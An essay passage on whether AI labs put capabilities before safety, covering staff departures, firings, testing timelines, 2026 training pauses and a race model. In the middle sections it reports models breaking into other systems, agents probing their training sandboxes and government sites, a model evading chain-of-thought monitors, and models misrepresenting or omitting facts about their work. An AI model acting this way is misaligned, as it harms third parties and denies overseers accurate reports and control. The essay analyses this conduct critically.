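*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes Heidecke's exit as the latest in a long line of departures and disbanded teams. The list looks bad, but OpenAI kept recreating the posts, which it would have had little reason to do if it had simply been cutting safety work. The Preparedness team shows how hard the changes are to interpret. OpenAI moved the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, then gave up the job to become an intern on a healthcare team. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*,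 a spokesperson said that several teams now shared the work and that the Safety Advisory Group had taken over all governance. The next year OpenAI hired another head of preparedness.

Merging teams can help safety. When OpenAI dissolved Superalignment, several safety experts told The Information that separating those researchers from everyone else might have been a mistake from the start, partly because it set the two groups against each other. A safety researcher who sits with the people training a model can find a problem while it is still easy to fix. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* reports that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, defended the July 2026 merger by saying it would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches.

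The risk is that the safety staff lose their independence. They now answer to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. When the two sides disagree about a deadline, Glaese can settle it before anyone higher up hears of it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) describes a memo in which Chen also wrote about faster training and shorter release cycles. Shorter cycles are a good reason to involve safety staff sooner, but they also leave those staff less time to object. An organisation chart can't show which effect is stronger. It would be more useful to compare how often safety staff delayed launches before and after the merger.

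### Three dismissals

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety or alignment researchers, Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had publicly expressed alarm about AI in the preceding weeks. Balesni, for example, had posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone. Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI said it fired them for mishandling sensitive information outside its established procedures, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*.

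The three believe this was a pretext. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him in the exit call of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Korbak said his offence was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the breach, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni thinks OpenAI fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

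OpenAI responded on October 9 that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement, in which the company also insists that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI didn't say what the further breach was, and the accusation against the company is unproven, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* notes that most commenters outside OpenAI sided with the researchers, largely because of the company's record. That record is a fair reason for suspicion, but it isn't evidence of what the three did.

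OpenAI had made a similar accusation in 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on it, for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Safety researchers talk to outside organisations more than most staff do, so they have more opportunities to break rules on confidential information, or to find that a rule is stricter than they thought. This could help explain why five people with safety backgrounds were dismissed, so the dismissals may not be a pattern of punishment. To tell punishment from ordinary discipline, we would need to know how OpenAI treats a capabilities researcher who shares the same kind of material with, say, a chip supplier.

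The open letter contains a point in OpenAI's favour. The three researchers wrote that until that week they "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly", and that the company encouraged them to consult independent safety groups, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. If so, OpenAI had no settled practice of punishing staff for this before October 2026. The researchers feared that the norms were changing. Wang warned that those who remained would conclude that they could be next if they raised concerns. They might well conclude this even if OpenAI fired the three for good reasons, and safety reviewers' fear of objecting would affect launches in much the same way as an unwritten rule.

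None of the three has said that they tried and failed to block a launch. Their dismissals are some evidence of a capabilities-first policy, but weaker evidence than if a lab had punished someone for vetoing a launch.

### What the leavers allege

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, most recently on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Coxon didn't work on safety, and so had less professional interest than a safety researcher in complaining about safety budgets.

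Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon accepted that the labs' safety work was genuine but thought it inadequate for the pressure they were under. Researchers could see the danger and carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Each may be right about the competitor, but if everyone reasons this way, nobody slows down. Competitive pressure can therefore keep people inside a lab working without any order from the chief executive.

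Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. An employee gains little by saying this about an employer that is about to sell shares to the public, so the reply is credible evidence of what Hubinger believes. It also suggests that Anthropic tolerated unusually frank dissent, which is hard to reconcile with an enforced rule against objecting.

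Anthropic's official position at the time was that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Critics have looked for a stated priority like this, but this one puts safety first. Like most such statements, it was easy to make. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards until February 2026, had said when he left that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", as quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He didn't say which actions he meant.

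David Robinson was better placed than Coxon to know OpenAI's rules. He spent three and a half years there, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for twelve major launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. If managers had received a standing instruction to put launches before safety, he would probably have known about it. His essay in *The Atlantic* instead blames a culture of extreme confidence, in which people assume they can solve problems as they come up. *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* quotes his description of his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who "try to make good choices". He wants AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning.

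However, part of what Robinson calls culture is policy. He criticises OpenAI's reliance on "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems emerge. OpenAI's leaders chose this approach deliberately and have defended it for years. They argue that people need time to get used to AI, and that the public will expose flaws testers miss while the stakes are still fairly low. This is a real argument for releasing early, but it was stronger when the worst a model could do was write something offensive. It gets weaker as a single failure becomes more dangerous, which is Robinson's main point. Iterative deployment commits OpenAI in advance to adding some safeguards after launch, though it doesn't explicitly rank capabilities above safety.

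OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It had paused some training that August, but only after its models had broken into another company.

### Who leaves, and who can speak

People who resign in protest are not a fair sample of a lab's staff. In an invented example, 20 of a lab's 100 safety researchers think the lab is reckless. Over a year, half of those 20 leave, along with 5% of the other 80. Ten of the 14 who left, or 71%, think the lab is reckless, compared with 20% of the original team. Journalists would hear mostly from those ten, since the other four have less to say.

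Long lists of departures are also hard to interpret. Besides Sutskever and Leike, Fortune (2024) named eight safety researchers who had left OpenAI by that August, including the co-founder John Schulman. To know whether that is a lot, we would need the size of the safety teams and the rate at which other staff were leaving. Many people outside safety left too. Murati and McGrew, who had helped turn down the Superalignment team's requests, both announced their departures in September 2024. If safety staff leave at the same rate as everyone else, their departures are better evidence about the market for AI researchers than about safety.

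Until 2024 OpenAI's separation agreement also contained a non-disparagement clause that let the company take back a former employee's vested equity for criticising OpenAI, or even for acknowledging that the clause existed. Departing employees who refused to sign would forfeit their equity too. Kahn's sources asked to remain anonymous partly because of this. The terms became public in May 2024 after Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April, refused to sign. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He added that OpenAI had never taken anyone's equity under it, and promised to fix the paperwork.

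So the public criticism may overstate how worried a lab's staff are, because worried people are more likely to leave. Or it may understate their worry, because some of those people couldn't afford to talk. The agreements also show that a lab can have a strict written policy for years without the public hearing of it, since OpenAI had used such terms since at least 2019. The fact that nobody who left before 2024 described an order to put capabilities first is therefore weak evidence that there wasn't one. Robinson's and Coxon's silence about such an order is stronger evidence, because both were willing to criticise their former employers very harshly.

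Departures can also make a lab less cautious without anyone changing a rule. In the invented example, worried researchers fall from 20% of the team to 12% in a year, so fewer people will say yes the next time a manager asks whether a test result is serious enough to delay a launch. In October 2026 the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged people who prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies. If enough of them did, the companies would lose talent and public trust, which might force them to slow down, but their departure might also leave the most dangerous decisions to the people who worry least about them.

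## What does the timing of releases show?

OpenAI has hurried safety tests to meet a launch date, but in September 2026 it cancelled a launch because of what its tests found. The cancellation is hard to reconcile with a rule that capabilities always come first. It fits several milder explanations, including a rule that depends on what rivals do and a fear of lawsuits.

Launch dates are public, which makes timing easier to study than budgets or private meetings. But a date means little unless we also know how long the testers had, whether leaders set the date before testing ended, whether a rival's launch changed it, and whether a failed test ever stopped a launch. Many software companies announce a date before they finish testing, which is fairly harmless if the date can move, but only a bad test result shows whether it can.

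The length of testing matters because some flaws take time to find. Suppose testers need 60 days on average to find a particular flaw, and have the same chance of finding it each day. The probability that they find it within t days is

1 − e^(−t/60)

which is 95% for six months of testing and 11% for one week. If automation makes the testers ten times faster, a week gives them a 69% chance. A lab that cuts testing from six months to a week would need to work about 26 times faster to be as thorough as before. (The 60 days are invented.) So a shorter test isn't necessarily a worse one, but the lab has to show that it really has speeded up that much.

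### GPT-4o

OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. That July, *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risk into about a week to meet a launch date its leaders had already set. One person told the newspaper that OpenAI "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". A member of the preparedness team said the team had completed the tests but admitted this wasn't the best way to do them. OpenAI denied cutting corners.

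*The Wall Street Journal* added in September 2024 that executives had wanted to release the model ahead of Google. It also reported that safety staff worked 20-hour days without time to double-check their results, and that a later analysis found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. The system card, which OpenAI published almost three months after the launch, rated the persuasion risk "medium". By that rating, OpenAI's framework at the time permitted the release.

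GPT-4o's release looks bad on the length of testing, the fixed date and the influence of a rival. We don't know what OpenAI would have done if a test had clearly failed that week. But in June it delayed GPT-4o's new voice mode by a month, partly to make the model better at refusing certain content.

The parents of Adam Raine make a stronger claim about the same launch in a lawsuit they filed against OpenAI and Altman in August 2025. Adam, who was 16, died by suicide that April after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege that Altman brought the launch forward to beat Google, cut months of planned safety testing to a week, and personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death.

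If Altman did overrule them, he made the kind of single top-level decision at issue in *Pembaur*, and he had an obvious alternative. But the complaint repeats the remark about the after-party, so the lawsuit and the *Post* are not independent evidence that the tests were rushed. The allegation about Altman's personal role is new, and proving it would take a message from him or testimony from someone he overruled.

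### From months to days

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing eight people familiar with the process, that OpenAI was giving some testers days to evaluate its models, down from months. One person who had six months to test GPT-4 said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. For o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI was about to release, some testers had less than a week. Former staff also worried that OpenAI tested earlier versions of a model and then released a slightly different one. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the versions were basically identical. METR noted that its own evaluation of o3 before launch was done in a relatively short time.

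A decline like this over two years is what drift would produce, but OpenAI's leaders could not claim to be unaware of it after the report. From then on, the company was defending the shorter tests, however they came about. Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety systems, told the newspaper that OpenAI had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Comparable figures for other labs would help a lot, but no lab routinely publishes when its testing began and ended. The date of a model's safety report is a poor substitute, because a late report doesn't prove that the tests were late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental, in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and took about six weeks to publish its model card. These delays meant that nobody outside the labs could check the tests before the public was using the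 models. Several labs did this in the same year, which points more towards competitive pressure than towards one leader's rule.

### An update that some testers doubted

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it excessively flattering. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its standard tests had looked good and users in a small trial had liked the new version, but some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at the time, so it had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable results. It launched the update, began withdrawing it three days later, and described the decision to launch as "the wrong call".

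OpenAI put a measure of popularity ahead of its testers' objections, though nobody seems to have been short of time. This problem is probably more common than haste. But there is no sign that OpenAI punished the testers, and it responded by promising to block future launches over behavioural problems even when a model scored well. A company that enforced an unwritten rule against safety objections would have had little reason to make that promise in public. The promise also meant outsiders could watch for whether OpenAI released a model that was better at its work but behaved worse.

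### Astra

OpenAI had such a model in September 2026. The decision came in the middle of an unusually well-documented few months for its Astra models.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that models it was testing broke into Hugging Face |
| July to August | It pauses some training for two weeks and holds its largest planned run for longer |
| August 7 | It cannot rule out that Astra has critical cyber capabilities, and slows the model's development |
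| August 28 | It restarts the large run, meant for future versions of Astra |
| September 1 | It confirms that Astra has reached the critical threshold |
| September 3 | It releases GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations, with wider access to follow |
| September 20 | Another model gets online during training, and a second pause begins |
| September 28 | It cancels the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| October 1 | It resumes frontier training |
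| November 17 | It releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates the August finding to the night before the announcement. A model at the critical level can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that when experts set Astra against a hardened browser, it built an attack that broke out of the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer as soon as someone opened a web file.

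OpenAI's framework required stronger safeguards for such a model during development as well as at release. The company trained Astra to refuse more cyber requests. In tests that used known tricks for getting round its safeguards, Astra's refusal rate was 91.5%, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reproduced the conditions of the Hugging Face incident with decoy targets. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

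OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling this reasoning and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI was somewhat reassured that the model mostly did this when instructed and that it behaved better overall. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, discussed possible remedies with reporters, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, but the company released the model before it had one. The UK AI Security Institute also found Astra more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

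Poor safety results didn't always stop a launch, but they did stop GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them what it had done. In some tests it misrepresented its actions. It was also less likely than its predecessor to give up on a hard task, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports Jain's explanation that persistence and staying in scope are difficult to balance. By holding the model back, OpenAI kept the promise it had made after the flattering update to handle a similar situation differently.

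In the system card for GPT-6.2, the successor to GPT-6.1, OpenAI reports that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra "to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the card at length. This problem seems very similar to one of the faults that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra doesn't show how much GPT-6.2 improved on the cancelled model, and OpenAI found GPT-6.2 similar to GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests. But OpenAI hasn't published the standard that GPT-6.1 failed to meet, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the same standard or a lower one.

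### What the pauses cost

The two training pauses lasted 14 and 11 days. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes OpenAI as trying to regain the initiative, so it may have had no lead to spare, which would make any delay hurt more. But the pauses set OpenAI back less than the number of days suggests, because neither stopped the whole company.

The first pause covered only some training, and smaller runs then resumed under stricter controls while the largest stayed on hold. If OpenAI paused that run around the time it disclosed the breach, the hold lasted a little over five weeks. The second pause was broader and included tests and some internal use of the most capable models, but product launches continued. The change log of the GPT-6 system card, which OpenAI keeps on its safety site, has entries for GPT-6 Sol and Luna on September 22 and for a set of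 agents called "dots" a week later.

OpenAI never published an original launch date for GPT-6 Astra, but the August finding can't have delayed it by more than 27 days, because the model was released 27 days after the finding. GPT-6.2 Astra arrived between two and a half and seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have, depending on when in October OpenAI had meant to launch. In the meantime, customers still had GPT-6 Astra and also got the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol, whose prices OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* uses as a comparison. OpenAI kept the underlying Astra model to work on.

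In addition to the time lost, OpenAI used a vast amount of computing power on AI agents that looked for ways out of its training environments, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still gave models limited access to the internet. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access. This lasting restriction is perhaps a bigger concession than either pause.

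A company that put capabilities first in every case would not have sacrificed this much. But the sacrifice was too small for us to infer what OpenAI would do if a problem took six months to fix.

### Why did OpenAI stop?

A conditional policy can explain the pauses, but only if the condition is the exception in OpenAI's framework, which a rival's release can trigger. OpenAI didn't claim that this had happened, so the framework required it to hold Astra back, and it did. A looser policy of carrying on for as long as competitors do fits the pauses much less well. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* recounts that OpenAI announced the first pause days after its closest competitor, Anthropic, had said that Anthropic's safeguards made one unnecessary.

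Public pressure is a more obvious explanation for the pauses, since both followed embarrassing incidents. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) places the second pause just hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites, at a time when lawmakers were pressing labs to slow down. That timing looks like damage control, but OpenAI's own count suggests an earlier start. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that count, and 11 days before October 1 is September 20, the day a model in training got through a gap in the network restrictions. If OpenAI's count is right, the pause began five days before the public heard about it. The first pause was also over by the time OpenAI described it in August. Pausing quietly and announcing it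 later is an odd way to appease critics, though it could still be a way to avoid worse headlines.

Fear of liability can influence a company even when the public isn't watching. A company that knows its models have broken into someone else's systems and keeps training without changes gives a future plaintiff a strong argument. In late August, Alabama opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. The investigation came too late to have caused the first pause, but lawyers could have anticipated it. At least in public, the federal government opposed slowing down. President Trump said in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

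OpenAI also had reason to worry about losing staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, safety staff still had some influence in the summer of 2026, because the company cared whether they stayed.

The cancelled release is better evidence of restraint than either pause. GPT-6.1 Astra hadn't broken into anything, and nobody outside OpenAI would have seen the test results if the company had launched it with a bland system card. But the cancellation came three days after more bad publicity, and a model that misreports its own work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so a purely commercial company might have held it back too. OpenAI could have had both motives, but it has not yet had to cancel a model that was profitable and safe for its customers yet dangerous to everyone else.

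OpenAI had delayed a launch before any of these incidents. In July 2025 Altman postponed a model that anyone would be able to download and modify, saying it needed more safety tests and couldn't "be pulled back" once it was out, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*. The company released it less than a month later. So far, the delays have lasted weeks and ended in a launch.

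### Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos, a model with unusually strong cyber abilities, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. It released a safer version in June, and Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, called that launch "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's staged release of Astra followed much the same plan.

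A restricted release gives up sales to the general public and gives defenders a head start on attackers. It is evidence that Anthropic will delay revenue because of the risk of misuse, but it doesn't slow capabilities work, since the lab can keep training the next model and use the current one internally. OpenAI's pauses in training are more direct evidence of whether a lab will slow its progress towards stronger models. Anthropic did nothing comparable until the six-week training delay it announced in November.

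### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, 1,134 people, nearly all employees of leading AI companies, published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A copy of the list posted that day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, with 267 of the total anonymous. Amodei signed, as did Pachocki and Mark Chen of OpenAI. Anthropic endorsed the letter as a company, in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording.

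The signatories asked for the means to slow down but didn't commit themselves or their employers to doing it, so signing required very little of a chief executive. The letter is more useful as evidence of competitive pressure, because some signatories set the pace at their companies. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, as The Decoder notes. Leaders have an interest in blaming competition for their choices, but the hundreds of junior employees who signed have less reason to do so.

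Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Contrary to what the game predicts, OpenAI paused that summer while Anthropic carried on, and it still launched GPT-6 Astra in the same week that Anthropic, Meta and Google announced updates to their leading models. The dilemma seems to apply less strongly to delays of a few weeks, perhaps because a second breach would have hurt OpenAI more than the lost time. Competition is therefore a better excuse for refusing to stop for six months than for giving GPT-4o's testers one week instead of three.

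## Can a lab's strategy be attributed to one leader?

It is fair to blame a chief executive for particular decisions, such as how long to test a model. There is much less evidence that a different leader would have kept OpenAI, or any other frontier lab, out of the AI race.

### The case against Altman

Tech Brew reports that Dario Amodei wrote in his private notes that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". According to Reuters, Sutskever reached much the same view, telling the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal". Their conclusions are more independent than much of the testimony against Altman, because the two men were never close friends, and Sutskever wrote his memo three years after Amodei left in 2020, using material mostly from Murati.

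A chief executive's powers strengthen the case for attributing a lab's strategy to one leader. A chief executive who controls the budget can withhold chips from a team without announcing any rule. OpenAI's chief executive also appoints the Safety Advisory Group and, as Microsoft's unreviewed test in India showed, decides much of what the board hears.

Altman also had some influence over who could remove him. When he became chief executive, he privately agreed with Brockman and Sutskever to resign if they both asked him to. The board later worried that he had in effect appointed a "shadow board", according to Farrow and Marantz, as quoted by thezvi. All three men confirmed the pact, though Brockman called it informal and Altman disputed that he had made it in exchange for the job. Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it wasn't feasible until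 several directors left and most of those remaining were not obviously friendly with Altman.

When one person has this much power, their priorities can become the lab's without any directive. Altman testified that he and his co-founders started OpenAI partly because they didn't think any one person should control AGI (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

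If the problem was Altman, though, OpenAI should have become a different company without him. In November 2023 its directors tried to find out.

### Five days in November 2023

On Friday, November 17, four directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They were Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the website Quora. They also took Brockman off the board, and he quit. Murati became interim chief executive. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that nobody had warned him, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

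That weekend the directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever opposed it, and the talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Meanwhile, Altman had set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house in San Francisco.

Fortune (2023) reported that by Sunday, Murati was planning to rehire Altman and Brockman. The directors replaced her that night with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video streaming site Twitch. Microsoft had reportedly been working for Altman's return until late that day. It then announced that it would hire him and Brockman to lead a new research team. According to The American Bazaar, it had finished the legal work for a subsidiary that could also take on their colleagues within 24 hours.

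On Monday, OpenAI's staff began signing a letter in which they threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and reinstated him. Sutskever was among the signers. More than 700 people had signed within three days, according to Columbia Journalism Review, out of a workforce that *The Philadelphia Inquirer* put at 770.

The board agreed on November 21 to take Altman back. Shear left after about 72 hours in the job, and wrote that this outcome had "maximized safety alongside doing right by all stakeholders", as quoted in Fortune. Three of the four directors who had fired Altman resigned. The fourth, D'Angelo, served on the new board with Bret Taylor, a software executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

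### What each side wanted

The directors who removed Altman do not seem to have been trying to slow OpenAI down. Emmett Shear, whom they appointed interim CEO, checked their reasons before accepting and wrote that they hadn't removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety". He added that he wasn't crazy enough to take the job without the board's support for selling the models (Axios, *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO*, 2023). Still, Shear had publicly supported a slowdown in AI, according to Axios' *Who is Emmett Shear, OpenAI's new interim CEO after Altman's ouster* (2023), so the directors were at least willing to appoint someone who held that view.

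The law firm WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews for the new board. According to a summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the previous board dismissed Altman because of a loss of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm produced no written report, and some of Farrow and Marantz's sources thought the review was too narrow. Still, its finding about the directors' motives is consistent with Toner's testimony that there was no single cause.

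The staff letter, which Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* prints in full, doesn't mention the pace of development either. The staff complained that the directors had never provided written evidence for their allegations, and that the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The staff also praised OpenAI's safety work. The letter therefore shows that the 700 employees who signed it had lost confidence in the board, but not that they wanted to put capabilities first.

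People also had different reasons for signing. Sutskever signed three days after voting to fire Altman. He thought that otherwise "the company would be destroyed", according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial*. Others were presumably loyal to Altman, or worried that their shares would be worth little if OpenAI collapsed. Microsoft had promised everyone a job, which made threatening to resign much less risky.

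Nadella wanted to keep the team together, preferably somewhere Microsoft could use its work. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he testified, and he had hoped to stop Altman and Brockman from joining Google or Musk, or starting their own company. He also exchanged texts with Altman about possible new directors. That is a bad sign for the board's independence, because the directors would supervise Altman as chief executive and Microsoft was his main investor. But the new board wasn't completely friendly to them. It included D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman, and Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers.

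The episode was too short to be much of a test of leadership, because Shear had no time to change a budget or delay a model. It did show that the directors couldn't remove Altman. This gives some support for attributing the strategy to him, since a leader whom over 90% of the staff will publicly support could probably slow the company down and keep most of them.

But Microsoft's offer suggests that the same people would have continued the work outside OpenAI, with the same investor and fewer formal constraints than a nonprofit board imposed. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University predicted at the time that Altman's removal might simply shift the pace of commercialization out of OpenAI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Company that created ChatGPT is thrown into turmoil* (2023). None of the possible replacements offered to stop developing frontier models. Murati wanted Altman back, Shear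 insisted on selling the models, and Anthropic's leaders were already building a competitor.

### Leaders who disagree and build anyway

Altman, Amodei, Sutskever and Musk disagree about much, including one another's honesty, but each has concluded that he should build very powerful AI himself. Amodei blamed OpenAI's problems on Altman, but in 2026 Anthropic, the company Amodei runs, gave up its promise to hold back even if competitors didn't, and its board approved the change. Sutskever left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence, which has raised more than $3 billion. Musk was running xAI when he sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission.

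Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's "chief futurist", told the trial jury about an early example. In February 2018, Musk told a meeting of 50 to 60 employees that he was leaving OpenAI's board because Tesla would compete with it for engineers. Achiam said Musk was also unhappy with OpenAI's progress in overtaking Google's DeepMind and wanted to work separately so he could move faster, according to Local News Matters. Several safety staff asked what would happen if he started a race. Achiam told him that racing to AGI was unsafe, and Musk called him a "jackass". Amodei and another colleague later gave Achiam a trophy that read "Never stop being a jackass for safety", according to The American Bazaar.

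Achiam still works for OpenAI and holds more than $10 million of its equity, so he had a reason to help its case. Musk denied calling anyone a jackass, and said he might have said something friendly like "don't be a jackass", according to Lopatto. Achiam said Musk wanted to hurry because he feared that another company would reach AGI first and misuse it. Altman had used a similar argument to recruit Musk to OpenAI, telling him that Google shouldn't be the one to build AGI. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer suggested instead that Musk worried most about safety when somebody else was in control, Axios reported. Altman testified that Musk had insisted on complete control of a planned for-profit company in 2017, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

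Competition or selection could explain why such different people made the same choice. Someone who thinks nobody should race to AGI is unlikely to found a frontier lab, and investors are unlikely to choose that person to run one. Sutskever said in his deposition that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will probably be very good at handling power, and that choosing a leader would be "a lot like choosing between different politicians". If he is right, replacing one leader with another from the same small group may change little, even though each has plenty of power.

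Leaders have differed more over how carefully to race. xAI had a far smaller safety team than its rivals, for example, and Anthropic at first kept Claude Mythos from the general public. Competition is unlikely to explain differences like these, since all the labs faced it.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how competition could produce dangerous choices whoever is in charge. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds.

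*µ* determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds losing to another. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. If *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*. This raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the gain is *εse*/*µ*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*. That costs *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

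s = µ / (e × n)

or at total safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each chooses *s* = 1 / (1 × 2) = 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. Both teams would prefer a race in which everyone was careful, but neither gains by being more careful alone. The table shows how the answer changes with the number of teams and their enmity.

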